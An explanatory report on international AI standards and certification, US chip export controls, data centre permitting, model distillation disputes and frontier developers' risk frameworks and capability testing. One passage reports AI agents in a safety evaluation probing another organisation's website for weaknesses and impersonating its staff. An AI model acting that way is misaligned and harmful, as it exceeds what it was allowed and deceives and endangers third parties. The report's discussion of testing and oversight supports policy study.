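# International standards for advanced AI alongside national export controls and data centre policy

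## What is an international standard, and what does national compute policy do?

An international standard is a document that sets out agreed requirements or methods and has been adopted by a recognised body open to many countries. Companies follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract requires them to. Compute is the chips and data centre capacity used to train and run AI models, and national compute policy affects who gets it and where companies build it. Governments mainly use export controls and permitting. Export controls require exporters to get a government licence before sending listed goods, software or technology abroad. Permitting covers the approvals a data centre needs for its land, environmental effects, power supply and grid connection.

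Committees of engineers, company staff and officials were writing standards for electrical goods and screw threads long before AI. Compute policy is more recent. In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on AI chips to slow China's progress, and it later began to address how quickly data centres are built at home. Standards and compute policy are now both relevant to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

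### What counts as a standard

The usual definition of a standard comes from ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and IEC, the International Electrotechnical Commission, two non-governmental bodies in Geneva. Electropedia's *standard* (2013), an entry in IEC's online dictionary, defines a standard as a "document, established by consensus and approved by a recognized body", that provides rules, guidelines or characteristics for common and repeated use. The wording goes back to ISO/IEC (2004), a general vocabulary that the two organisations reconfirmed in February 2026. Consensus here means the absence of sustained opposition on important points and does not require unanimity.

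Roberts and Ziosi, in *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, contrast this narrow definition with a broader one from the political scientists Büthe and Mattli, which includes rules from business consortia and open source communities. Roberts and Ziosi use the narrow definition because the broad one covers too many different documents to analyse together. The narrow definition also has a practical advantage, because World Trade Organization (WTO) rules encourage countries to base their technical regulations on international standards where these exist. The WTO formally recognises ISO, IEC and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as makers of such standards, but consortium guidance has no such standing, whatever its quality.

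Under the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a technical regulation sets mandatory product characteristics. A law requiring all batteries to be rechargeable would be one example. Compliance with a standard is voluntary, according to the US International Trade Administration's summary of the agreement. A legislature can make a standard mandatory by citing it in a law.

A treaty, such as the WTO agreement, binds the states that join it. National committees vote on the text of a standard, but states do not sign it, and companies in any country may adopt it. A company writes its own policies and can change them at will. For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers how it manages the risks of its models.

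Companies adopt some standards without prompting. Two railways with different gauges cannot join their tracks, so both gain by agreeing on one. Roberts and Ziosi, who interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, see comparatively little demand for such standards in advanced AI, because one company's model seldom has to work with another's. AI agents that call other companies' software may have raised that demand since, though not much for safety standards. Most AI standards instead deal with harm to other people or friction between countries' rules, and companies typically need a legal, commercial or reputational reason to adopt them. The interviewees reported that few companies had adopted these standards.

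### Four kinds of AI standard

Some standards only define terms. ISO/IEC 22989, published in 2022, does this for AI, covering terms such as bias and fairness. It imposes no duties, but a contract or law that uses its definitions is more precise.

A measurement standard or test method sets out how to obtain results that others can compare with their own. ISO/IEC TS 12791, from 2024, covers statistical metrics for bias in AI systems, sources of bias, and ways to treat it. Roberts and Ziosi point out that the standard does not focus on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and doubt how well it applies to these models.

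Management system standards cover how an organisation is run and set few requirements for its products. ISO/IEC 42001, the main one for AI, requires a company to assign responsibility, assess risks, document decisions, monitor performance and respond when problems emerge. The company largely decides how to do these things.

A performance requirement specifies the result a system must achieve, such as a maximum error rate or a type of attack it must withstand. Examples from advanced AI are scarce. The closest that Roberts and Ziosi list is P3419, a project of the engineers' association IEEE to set criteria for evaluating large language models, but such criteria don't amount to a required result. A developer can therefore run a management system that fully meets ISO/IEC 42001 and still release a model that would fail a performance requirement, if one existed.

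### From document to certificate

Evidence that a company follows a standard comes from conformity assessment, not from the standard's publication. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020) defines conformity assessment as demonstrating that an object, which may be a product, process, person or organisation, meets specified requirements.

When a company itself attests that it meets a standard, it makes a declaration, even if an outside consultant does the checking under its control. Certification has to come from a third party that is independent of the company and has no interest as a user of its products. An accreditation body, in turn, attests that a certifier is competent, impartial and consistent.

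ISO/IEC 42001 has been through the whole chain, from publication to accredited certification. ISO and IEC published it in December 2023, and their direct role ended there. ISO does not certify companies or let anyone use its logo in connection with certification. Private certification bodies certify companies instead. Anthropic (2025) announced in January 2025 that one of them, Schellman Compliance, had certified its AI management system. In this kind of audit, the certifier gathers information about the system and evaluates it against requirements known in advance. It then reviews the findings and issues a certificate if it decides they show conformity. The ANSI National Accreditation Board, an American body, has accredited Schellman.

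An international association, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated, sits above the national accreditors and recently took over the work of two older bodies. It aims to make accreditation in one country credible in another. Governments and accreditors can go further through mutual recognition, which ISO's *Conformity assessment* describes as formal acceptance of each other's testing, inspection, certification or accreditation results. Without it, an exporter may have to repeat the same test in every market.

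After issuing a certificate, the certifier repeats its checks at intervals and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the company no longer meets the requirements. Customers can look up some of this information. For example, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), in the public register of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has an ISO/IEC 42001 entry that Anthropic created or renewed in October 2025.

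When Schellman issued that first certificate, certifiers had only a general standard for auditing management systems of any type. In July 2025, ISO (2025) and IEC published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds AI-specific requirements for the bodies that audit and certify AI management systems. Accreditation remains optional, according to ISO's *How to become a certification body*, so a buyer who sees a certificate still has to check who issued it and whether that body is accredited.

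By 2026 Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and IBM all held ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, according to Anda Bologa of CEPA, a policy research institute. Bologa calls the standard AI's first global trust mark, but explains that a certificate means an outside auditor has confirmed that the company has a process for managing AI risks. It does not guarantee that nobody can misuse Claude or that ChatGPT will answer accurately. The certificates vary in scope. OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page describes a management system that covers its consumer and business products and models, while Amazon, Google and Microsoft obtained certificates for parts of their AI operations.

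### How export licensing works

An export licence is a government document that authorises one specific export transaction. About 95 percent of items exported from the United States need no licence, according to the International Trade Administration's *U.S. Export Licenses*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in the Commerce Department licenses exports of AI chips, and the State Department licenses exports of most weapons.

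The exporter is responsible for finding out whether a sale needs a licence. It first looks for the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number; the most important one for advanced AI chips is 3A090. It then checks the buyer and the intended use against a set of prohibitions. Finally, it consults a BIS chart that matches classifications with destination countries. If any of these steps shows that a licence is needed and no exception applies, the exporter files an application, which BIS can approve, approve with conditions or refuse.

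Export licence conditions can cover more than the shipment itself. A January 2026 rule in the Federal Register allows BIS to consider licences for certain advanced chips bound for China if, among other things, total shipments of the product to China and Macau are no more than half the volume sold for use in the United States. The buyer must also screen its own customers to keep prohibited parties from using the chips over a network.

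*Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, describes several kinds of American controls on AI. Some cover listed items, such as a class of chip. Others cover named buyers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) keeps an Entity List of organisations, including Huawei, that cannot receive controlled goods without a licence. A third kind depends on what the buyer will use the goods for, such as making advanced semiconductors. BIS also restricts services, so an American engineer may need a licence to help a Chinese factory produce advanced chips even if no American goods are involved.

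These rules would achieve little if they stopped at the US border, because Nvidia and other American designers have long had their chips made in Taiwan. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* extend US jurisdiction to goods made abroad, and the paragraph on advanced computing applies two tests. Under the first, which concerns the product, a chip must belong to a listed advanced class and be either the direct product of specified US technology or software, or the output of a plant whose essential equipment derives from such technology. Chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and production tools, so few advanced chips fall outside this test.

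The second test concerns the destination. In the 2024 text, it covered certain groups of countries, and sales anywhere to companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. BIS has since made the scope worldwide and kept it so in its latest chip rule, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). If a foreign-made chip meets both tests, the seller must check the item, buyer, use and destination, as for a chip exported from the United States, to determine whether it needs a licence.

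Few other governments can do the same. CSIS found that no US ally has a meaningful equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, and that most allied systems rest on control lists that require unanimous agreement among many countries. The United States still depends on those allies. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the lithography machines that make cutting-edge chips.

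### What a data centre needs before it can open

A large AI data centre can draw as much electricity as a city, and no single permit covers it. In the United States, the developer usually starts with the county or city, which decides whether the zoning allows the building. State regulators issue most air pollution permits, which backup diesel generators and on-site gas turbines tend to need. Filling in wetlands requires a permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers. If the project sits on federal land, takes federal money or depends on a federal permit, a federal agency may also have to study its environmental effects under the National Environmental Policy Act.

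Getting power is often the slowest part of building a data centre. The developer must reach an agreement with the local utility, which studies whether the grid can carry the load and may have to build new lines or substations first. State utility commissions often help decide who pays for them.

Governments want to shorten all this for economic and strategic reasons. Chips lose value quickly as newer ones arrive, so an owner who waits two years for a grid connection loses much of what they spent on them. Developers can also take their money to another state or country. US officials also argue that, for security, the compute behind the most capable models should be in the United States. Successive presidents have issued executive orders to speed construction, and the UK has set up AI Growth Zones with similar aims. But faster approval has drawbacks. The reviews exist because neighbours live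 with the noise, exhaust and demand for water, and other customers may end up paying for the grid.

None of these approvals depends on what a company does with its models once the data centre is running. The county that approves the site has no reason to ask about that, and usually has no authority to.

### Timeline, October 2022 to December 2026

CSIS and Morrison Foerster between them trace most of the export-control steps. *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains the partial reopening of sales to China.

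- October 2022: BIS requires licences for high-end AI chips and chipmaking equipment going to China.
- October 2023: BIS extends the controls to slightly slower chips that US designers had been selling to China instead.
- December 2023: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42001.
- December 2024: BIS adds 140 companies to the Entity List and restricts high-bandwidth memory.
- January 2025: BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing framework for AI chips.
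- January 2025: President Biden orders agencies to offer federal land for AI data centres.
- May 2025: The Trump administration announces that it will not enforce the Diffusion Rule.
- July 2025: President Trump orders agencies to speed up federal permits for large data centres.
- July 2025: ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 for certifiers of AI management systems.
- December 2025: Trump says approved Chinese customers may buy Nvidia's H200 chip, with 25 percent of the revenue going to the US government.
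- January 2026: BIS begins case-by-case review of licences for H200-class chips to China.
- July 2026: The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC publish their first standard to help companies comply with the EU AI Act.
- November 2026: BIS restricts remote access to advanced chips by Chinese companies and rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule.
- December 2026: Public comment on the November rule continues, with a deadline of 19 January 2027.

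### What each tool decides

The November 2026 rule also removed the export classification for model weights, the numbers learned in training that let anyone who has them run the model. BIS had created that classification in the Diffusion Rule. The table shows which decisions each of the three tools covers after that change.

| Decision | Export licence | Data centre permit | International standard |
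|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets chips | Decides this, by item, buyer, use and destination | No role | No role, unless a government makes conformity a licence condition |
| Where companies install them | Limits the choice of country | Decides the site, and affects when it gets power | Can describe how to build and run a facility, but not where |
| How developers test models | No general requirement | No role | Can set methods and pass marks; ISO/IEC 42001 mainly requires a process |
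| How developers protect model weights | No dedicated classification since November 2026 | No role | ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security in general |
| Who hears when something goes wrong | Exporters may have to report on shipments, not on model failures | Regulators may hear of pollution or safety breaches at the site | Can set a reporting procedure; a duty to tell a government needs a law or contract |

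## Why would a country that controls chips and data centres also want international standards?

The United States already decides which countries can buy the most advanced American AI chips, and it is trying to speed up data centre construction at home. The case for adding international standards rests on five claims: chip controls put no duties on American developers; the controls become less effective as AI gets cheaper; they also become less effective as capability spreads through published and copied models; accidents and misuse cross borders; and countries that want data centres may compete for them by demanding less of the companies that use them. Some of these claims have much better evidence than others.

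### What chip controls leave out

Export licences cover sales abroad, so a company that trains a model in Tennessee on chips it bought from Nvidia does not need one, however carelessly it tests the model or guards the weights. The better the controls work, the more frontier development takes place in the United States, and the more safety depends on how American companies test and secure their models. Faster permits for data centres have a similar effect, since they bring more compute to the country without adding any duties for developers.

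The gap in compute is large. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7 percent of the AI computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. This compares two sites, not two countries, and export controls may be only one cause of the difference.

The argument so far supports rules on American developers, which Congress could write without any other country, so international standards need a separate reason. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), asked Congress for mandatory national safety requirements and also called for compatible international standards.

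### The falling cost of a given capability

One reason is that other countries will be able to reach today's capabilities with fewer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year (cited in Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). Epoch worked out the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates over three years, using five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

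The price fell by an average of 47 percent a quarter. The fall was fastest just after a model first reached a given score, at 66 percent a quarter, and slowed to 32 percent two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. They caution that benchmarks are an imperfect guide to what AI costs in the market.

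Other estimates differ a good deal. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running a model falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes this to competition, better hardware and better algorithms. The causes matter for export controls because Chinese companies can use better algorithms but cannot freely buy the newest American hardware. Both estimates cover only the price of running a model, which must first be trained. For training, a post on the forum LessWrong, *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, suggests a much faster decline in the compute needed to match an earlier model, though some readers thought the figure too high.

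Chip controls delay a particular capability more than they prevent it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes letting countries import advanced chips only if they meet agreed safeguards for AI. Belfield acknowledges that the case would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers could spread training across many sites. The case still holds to some extent at the frontier, where costs are rising. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

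### Open weights and distillation

A country can also obtain a capability without developing it from scratch. When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them, and the developer cannot take them back. By late 2026 the best open-weight models came from Chinese companies and were some months behind the best closed models, whose developers keep the weights private.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that the gap briefly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. In March 2026, Anthropic's top model scored 1,503 on Arena, a leaderboard based on people's votes between models' answers. The top model from DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, scored 1,424. With that difference, voters should prefer the Anthropic model about 61 percent of the time, though the gap may be wider on hard technical tasks.

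According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that could run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on several measures. Export licences for data centre chips can do little about a model that runs on a home computer.

In distillation, a developer sends questions to a strong "teacher" model, keeps the useful answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report based on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, describes how researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 examples to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. A student model does not gain all of its teacher's abilities, and its developer still needs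 chips, but the developer pays for an expensive answer once and can reuse it many times.

In September 2026 the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies alleged that the six had extracted billions of tokens, the small units of text that models process, since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They said the companies used grey-market proxies known as transfer stations to get around regional restrictions, shared premium subscriptions across teams, and switched routes when a provider blocked them. They also alleged that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

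China's commerce ministry rejected these allegations. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a ministry spokesperson called distillation a common and neutral technique, said some American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese firms. Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

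Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, had already answered a White House official's accusation about Kimi K3 in July. Xia joked that the company must have set a world record, because Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*). *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that outside researchers also pointed to a lack of evidence at the time.

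Xia's dates make it doubtful that Fable 5 played a large role in K3, but they do not rebut the wider charge, since the agencies also list many older American models. The agencies' own dates are questionable too, because they describe DeepSeek distilling Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, before Anthropic released that model in late September 2025.

People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Even if it is only one factor, distillation would weaken chip controls, which do not restrict access to a model's answers. International standards could give Chinese developers the same tests to run as the American companies they are following,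 though they would not stop distillation or recall published weights.

### Harm across borders and competition for data centres

A company can sell access to its model around the world from a single data centre. AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, can also affect organisations that never chose to use them. Epoch AI reported that in October 2026 agents in another organisation's safety evaluation probed Epoch's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they reached no private data. The same could happen between organisations in different countries. Chip controls offer little protection against this, because the harm can come from a company that obtained its chips legally.

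Congress can require American developers to report such incidents, but it has much less power over a foreign developer whose model causes harm in the United States. Foreign governments have the same difficulty with American models. Shared test methods and reporting procedures would help both the United States and foreign governments. This is probably the best reason for making standards international, because it applies even if the chip controls work perfectly.

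The claim about data centres is less well supported. If one country requires developers to test their models before they can use a data centre there, another can offer land and power without the tests. A shared standard would remove that advantage. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026), a memo for the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a similar problem in cloud computing, where Chinese-linked customers have reached advanced chips through intermediaries in permissive jurisdictions. Tang and Tran expect demand to move again if countries define remote access differently.

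But those customers were avoiding limits on access, not safety tests. Developers also care about how soon a site can get power, which may matter more to them than the cost of testing. A country's laws can apply to any model sold there, wherever the developer trained it. The United States also influences which countries get enough chips to compete.

### Would a compute lead be enough?

The main alternative to international standards is to stay ahead and rely on domestic rules. Frontier models need more compute every year, and the United States has far more of it. Falling costs also help the leader. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open models are less of a threat than they seem because frontier models are also becoming cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Companies that rely on distillation need another developer's model to copy.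 US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that China could "never get ahead" this way, and the Shanghai Jiao Tong researchers warned that distillation could leave developers dependent on others' breakthroughs. A country with a secure lead would tend to discover dangerous capabilities first and could prepare defences without negotiating with its rivals.

This is a good argument about who leads, but a weaker one about safety. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is dangerous whether or not a better model exists elsewhere. The lead provides time, and the cost estimates give a rough idea of how much. Horinger has about a fourteenth of Colossus 2's capacity. If the compute needed for a given task fell as fast as its price, it would take little more than a year to make up for that difference at a 13-fold annual fall, and about 20 months at a fivefold one. The real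 delay could be longer, because part of the fall in price comes from hardware that China cannot easily buy. Horinger would also still be behind the frontier, which would have advanced in the meantime.

The US has also been willing to give up some of its lead. Tang and Tran cite an estimate that the January 2026 licensing policy would let Chinese buyers purchase just under a million H200 chips, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories would make that year. The Chinese government may not allow all of those purchases. Smugglers supply additional chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that $3 billion of chips reached China through Malaysia. Tang and Tran find it unclear whether US policy aims to cap China's capability, slow its progress or influence how it develops. Without a stated aim, nobody can say how large a lead would be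 enough.

### Could standards do harm, or change nothing?

Some critics worry that standards would lock in weak practice. A committee that works by consensus may settle on what its members already do, and once a law cites the standard, companies have less reason to go further. Large companies can spare staff to help write the standard and comply with it, which puts smaller competitors at a disadvantage. ISO/IEC 42001 partly supports these concerns, since it mainly requires a process and its best-known certificate holders are very large companies. A test's pass mark could also be out of date soon after a committee agrees on it. Stanford HAI reported that frontier models gained 30 percentage points in a year on Humanity's Last Exam, a deliberately difficult benchmark.

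The burden on small companies is the easier problem. Belfield would apply strict rules only above a threshold of training compute, which few companies reach and where compliance costs little compared with training. The threshold becomes less effective as training costs fall, because a dangerous model may eventually need less compute than the threshold. Lehane prefers rules that depend on capabilities and cover only the few leading laboratories. His employer, OpenAI, has an obvious interest in the rules, but exempting its smaller competitors would not clearly favour it. Weak practice is harder to avoid. Methods for testing and reporting may stay useful for years, but numerical pass marks would need frequent revision.

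The concern that shared standards help rivals catch up is most convincing when the standards include technical detail. A precise test for a dangerous capability gives anyone who wants to build that capability a target. An international standard describing the best ways to detect distillation would also help the companies that American developers want to stop. The NSA, CISA and the FBI advise American companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, and report that Chinese companies already check for such countermeasures.

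A common form for reporting accidents would reveal far less. Even without a standard, rivals can learn a lot about American models if they can query them millions of times. Standards bodies could publish test methods and keep the questions secret, but foreign governments would then have to trust whoever ran the tests.

Others argue that only binding limits matter. A developer can follow a voluntary standard while doing so is easy and drop it when a competitor seems close to a major advance. That may be when the danger is greatest, for instance if AI systems are doing most of the work of building their successors. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees reported low adoption, which lends this view some support. On this view, governments need the power to say no to developers. Belfield suggests that regulators might eventually approve frontier training runs in advance, and that governments could deny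 large numbers of chips to companies that reject oversight.

A regulator with that power would still have to decide what to measure. Belfield expects risk assessments to draw on the work of European and American standards bodies. A limit shared by several countries would depend on such work even more, because each government would need to trust that the others' tests measured the same thing. Such a limit would be hard to enforce without agreed methods. Critics are right that publishing a standard does not restrain anyone by itself, and Lehane accepts that industry standards should not replace federal law.

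### Complement, substitute or conflict

Standards and chip controls complement each other if each works better with the other in place. Controls might give governments a year in which only a few companies have a dangerous capability, and a standard might lead companies elsewhere to test for it once they reach the same level. Evidence of this would be foreign developers running those tests and withholding or fixing models that fail. The standard has added little if they publish the weights anyway.

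Standards and export controls are substitutes if one can achieve the other's purpose. The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips already requires Chinese buyers to screen their remote users. A reliable standard for such screening could let BIS approve sales that it would otherwise refuse. For that to work, auditors would have to be able to trace the chips and find that few had reached prohibited users, which Tang and Tran think would be very difficult inside China. Controls could also make standards less necessary if they kept dangerous capabilities out of foreign and open models for several years without any shared rules. Open models are only some months behind closed ones, which is evidence against that.

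Standards and export controls conflict if one weakens the other. Tang and Tran warn that new layers of monitoring can encourage China to rely on its own compute, which shortens the period in which American controls have any leverage. A standard that required such monitoring could have the same effect. Controls might also drive Chinese companies out of shared standards work. A Chinese withdrawal from a technical committee soon after a new chip rule would be good evidence of this if officials gave the rule as their reason. The timing alone would prove little, because Beijing has long wanted to reduce its reliance on American technology.

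## What could standards require of the companies that build frontier models?

A standard for frontier developers could cover how a company manages risk and when it must act, how it tests a model, how it argues that the model is safe enough, which incidents it reports, how people oversee its AI systems, and how much of its research those systems carry out. It could also cover the protection of model weights, though much of that depends on the data centre that holds them. A subject is ready for a standard when two competent assessors with the same evidence would usually reach the same verdict, and few of these subjects are ready yet.

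### Risk management and thresholds for action

A full risk management requirement would oblige a developer to identify the serious harms its model could cause, estimate how likely and severe they are, compare the estimates with limits it had set beforehand, and act if the model exceeded those limits. Existing international standards cover most of these steps but let the company set the limits.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires a company to choose its own criteria for acceptable AI risk, assess its systems against them and decide how to treat the risks it finds. An annex lists controls, and a company may leave one out if it explains why. ISO/IEC 23894, from 2023, gives fuller advice on assessing risk. It is guidance, so certifiers do not issue certificates against it. It adapts ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations of any kind, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives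 and leaves each organisation to set those objectives. An auditor can confirm that a developer considered whether its model might help someone build a weapon, but neither AI standard gives the auditor grounds to object to the amount of risk the developer accepted. The committees were writing for every sort of organisation, including a hospital that buys a chatbot, and no single limit would suit them all.

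Frontier developers have written their own frameworks to fill the gap. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* tracks three areas in which a model could cause severe harm: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement. It ties specific commitments to each of two capability thresholds, the higher of which is called Critical. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached Critical in cybersecurity, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its results, and began work on a new version of the framework.

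A threshold can change what a company does, but the company sets the threshold and can rewrite it. One clause of OpenAI's framework lets it adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparable model without comparable protection. To use the clause, according to the online critique *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and itself judge that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise. OpenAI would have less reason to use the clause if its rivals had adopted the same threshold.

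### How company frameworks compare with risk standards

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, October 2025), by a group led from the University of Oxford, is the closest comparison so far of company frameworks and international standards. It compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894, and draws on ISO/IEC Guide 51, on safety, and ISO 14971, on medical devices, where these help. It follows the stages of risk management in order, from who is responsible to how a company treats the risks it finds. It leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because risk management is only one component of a management system.

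The group compared only documents. A company may well do things internally that its framework omits, so the gaps they found are in what an outsider can check. Some of the frameworks have also changed since the comparison.

Both the standards and the companies' frameworks give named people responsibility for risk, compare results with criteria set in advance, choose safeguards accordingly and provide for updates. They differ most over what a threshold means. In the standards, the level of risk depends on the likelihood and severity of harm. Aviation, for example, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. AI companies mostly describe a capability, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and rarely estimate how often anyone would try or succeed. It is also unclear whether a given level in one company's framework represents the same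 risk in biology as in cybersecurity.

Ziosi and colleagues also found that the companies tend to start from a short list of catastrophic risks, whereas the standards require a systematic search for risks, including unfamiliar ones. The companies often mention red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but do not always say whether the testers were looking for new risks or checking safeguards against known ones.

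In other respects the companies are ahead of the standards. Several use a quick early test to decide whether a model needs a deeper one, which general risk standards rarely provide for. Some of their frameworks include procedures for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000 and ISO/IEC 23894 do not explicitly address, and some provide for outside testing. The frameworks also contain safeguards designed for AI, such as staged release and filters against misuse.

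The group recommends combining the two, with thresholds explicitly linked to severity and likelihood. The aviation limit rests on a long record of flights and failures, but frontier AI has no comparable record of catastrophes, so any figure for likelihood would be largely a matter of judgement. A single numerical limit for every developer would therefore be premature, but a standard could reasonably require each developer to publish its estimate and its reasoning. A project on frontier risk at INCITS, a US standards committee, might take up this requirement.

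### The EU code of practice

The most detailed common requirements for companies that build frontier models are in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Independent experts drafted it after consulting companies and others, but no standards body adopted it.

The chapter on safety and security applies to the most capable models and has ten commitments. A company that signs writes a safety framework and looks for risks its model could pose to society at large. It must always examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It then tests the model, estimates the risks and decides whether they are acceptable before going further. Other commitments cover safeguards, security, internal responsibilities, incident reports and record keeping. The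 company also sends the EU's AI Office a report on each model, and in most cases it should bring in independent outside evaluators.

The code goes well beyond ISO/IEC 42001 because it names particular risks and calls for evidence about a particular model. Each company still defines its own risk tiers and explains why it accepts the remaining risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), published in May, shows how the company's practices match the EU code and a Californian law on frontier AI. It lists ISO/IEC 42001 among the standards that informed the company's approach. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI will consider at least every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models, and will revise them if further training or new connections to other software raise the risk. In its blueprint for a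 federal law, OpenAI mentions that US companies have signed the EU code. Since these companies already prepare such reports for Brussels, a committee could use the code as a first draft for an international standard.

### Capability testing

A standard on capability testing would set out what to test for, when, under what conditions and how to report the result. Company policies already agree on much of the timing. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, describes policies that typically call for tests during training, before deployment and afterwards. These tests are meant to bring out everything the model can do, but the policies give companies much more discretion over how to do that than over when to test.

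A draft international standard, ISO/IEC 42119-8, covers benchmarking and red teaming, two methods of testing generative AI. In benchmarking, testers score the model's answers to a fixed set of questions or tasks. In red teaming, people or other models search for prompts that lead to harmful results. Benchmarks produce scores that others can compare, but they miss problems their designers did not think to test for. Red teams find unexpected problems, but their results depend on their skill and how long they spend, and a model may still produce harmful results even if a red team finds none.

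The draft covers systems that take a text prompt and return text. It suits chatbots better than agents that run programs and browse the web for hours, and many of the more worrying capabilities now appear in such agents. The draft would give testers a common procedure but would not set the score at which a system is too dangerous.

A hypothetical example shows how much the procedure matters. Two laboratories test the same model on the same 40 hacking tasks, and both consider a model dangerous if it solves at least half.

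| Condition | First laboratory | Second laboratory | What both should report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | A command line | A command line, a debugger and a program that scans code for weaknesses | Every tool and its version, and the instructions to the model |
| Attempts | One per task | Ten per task | The number of attempts, and whether one success is enough |
| Limit per attempt | 30 minutes | Four hours | The time, and how much text the model could generate in it |
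| Tasks solved | 6 (15 percent) | 34 (85 percent) | The outcome of each attempt at each task |
| Verdict | Below the threshold | Above the threshold | The threshold, and when the laboratory chose it |

The extra attempts could account for most of the difference. If the model had a 15 percent chance of success on every attempt at every task, it would fail ten times in a row on about 20 percent of tasks (0.85 to the tenth power) and solve the other 80 percent. If it instead had a 30 percent chance on half of the tasks and no chance on the others, its average would still be 15 percent, but ten attempts would solve only about 49 percent, just below the threshold. Nobody can tell from the first laboratory's score which case is closer to the truth.

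The second laboratory's full records would help. Suppose they show that 25 percent of its individual attempts succeeded. The rise from 15 to 25 percent might come from better tools and more time. It might also be chance, because the first laboratory's six successes in 40 individual attempts are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 29 percent. The first laboratory would have to repeat its test to find out.

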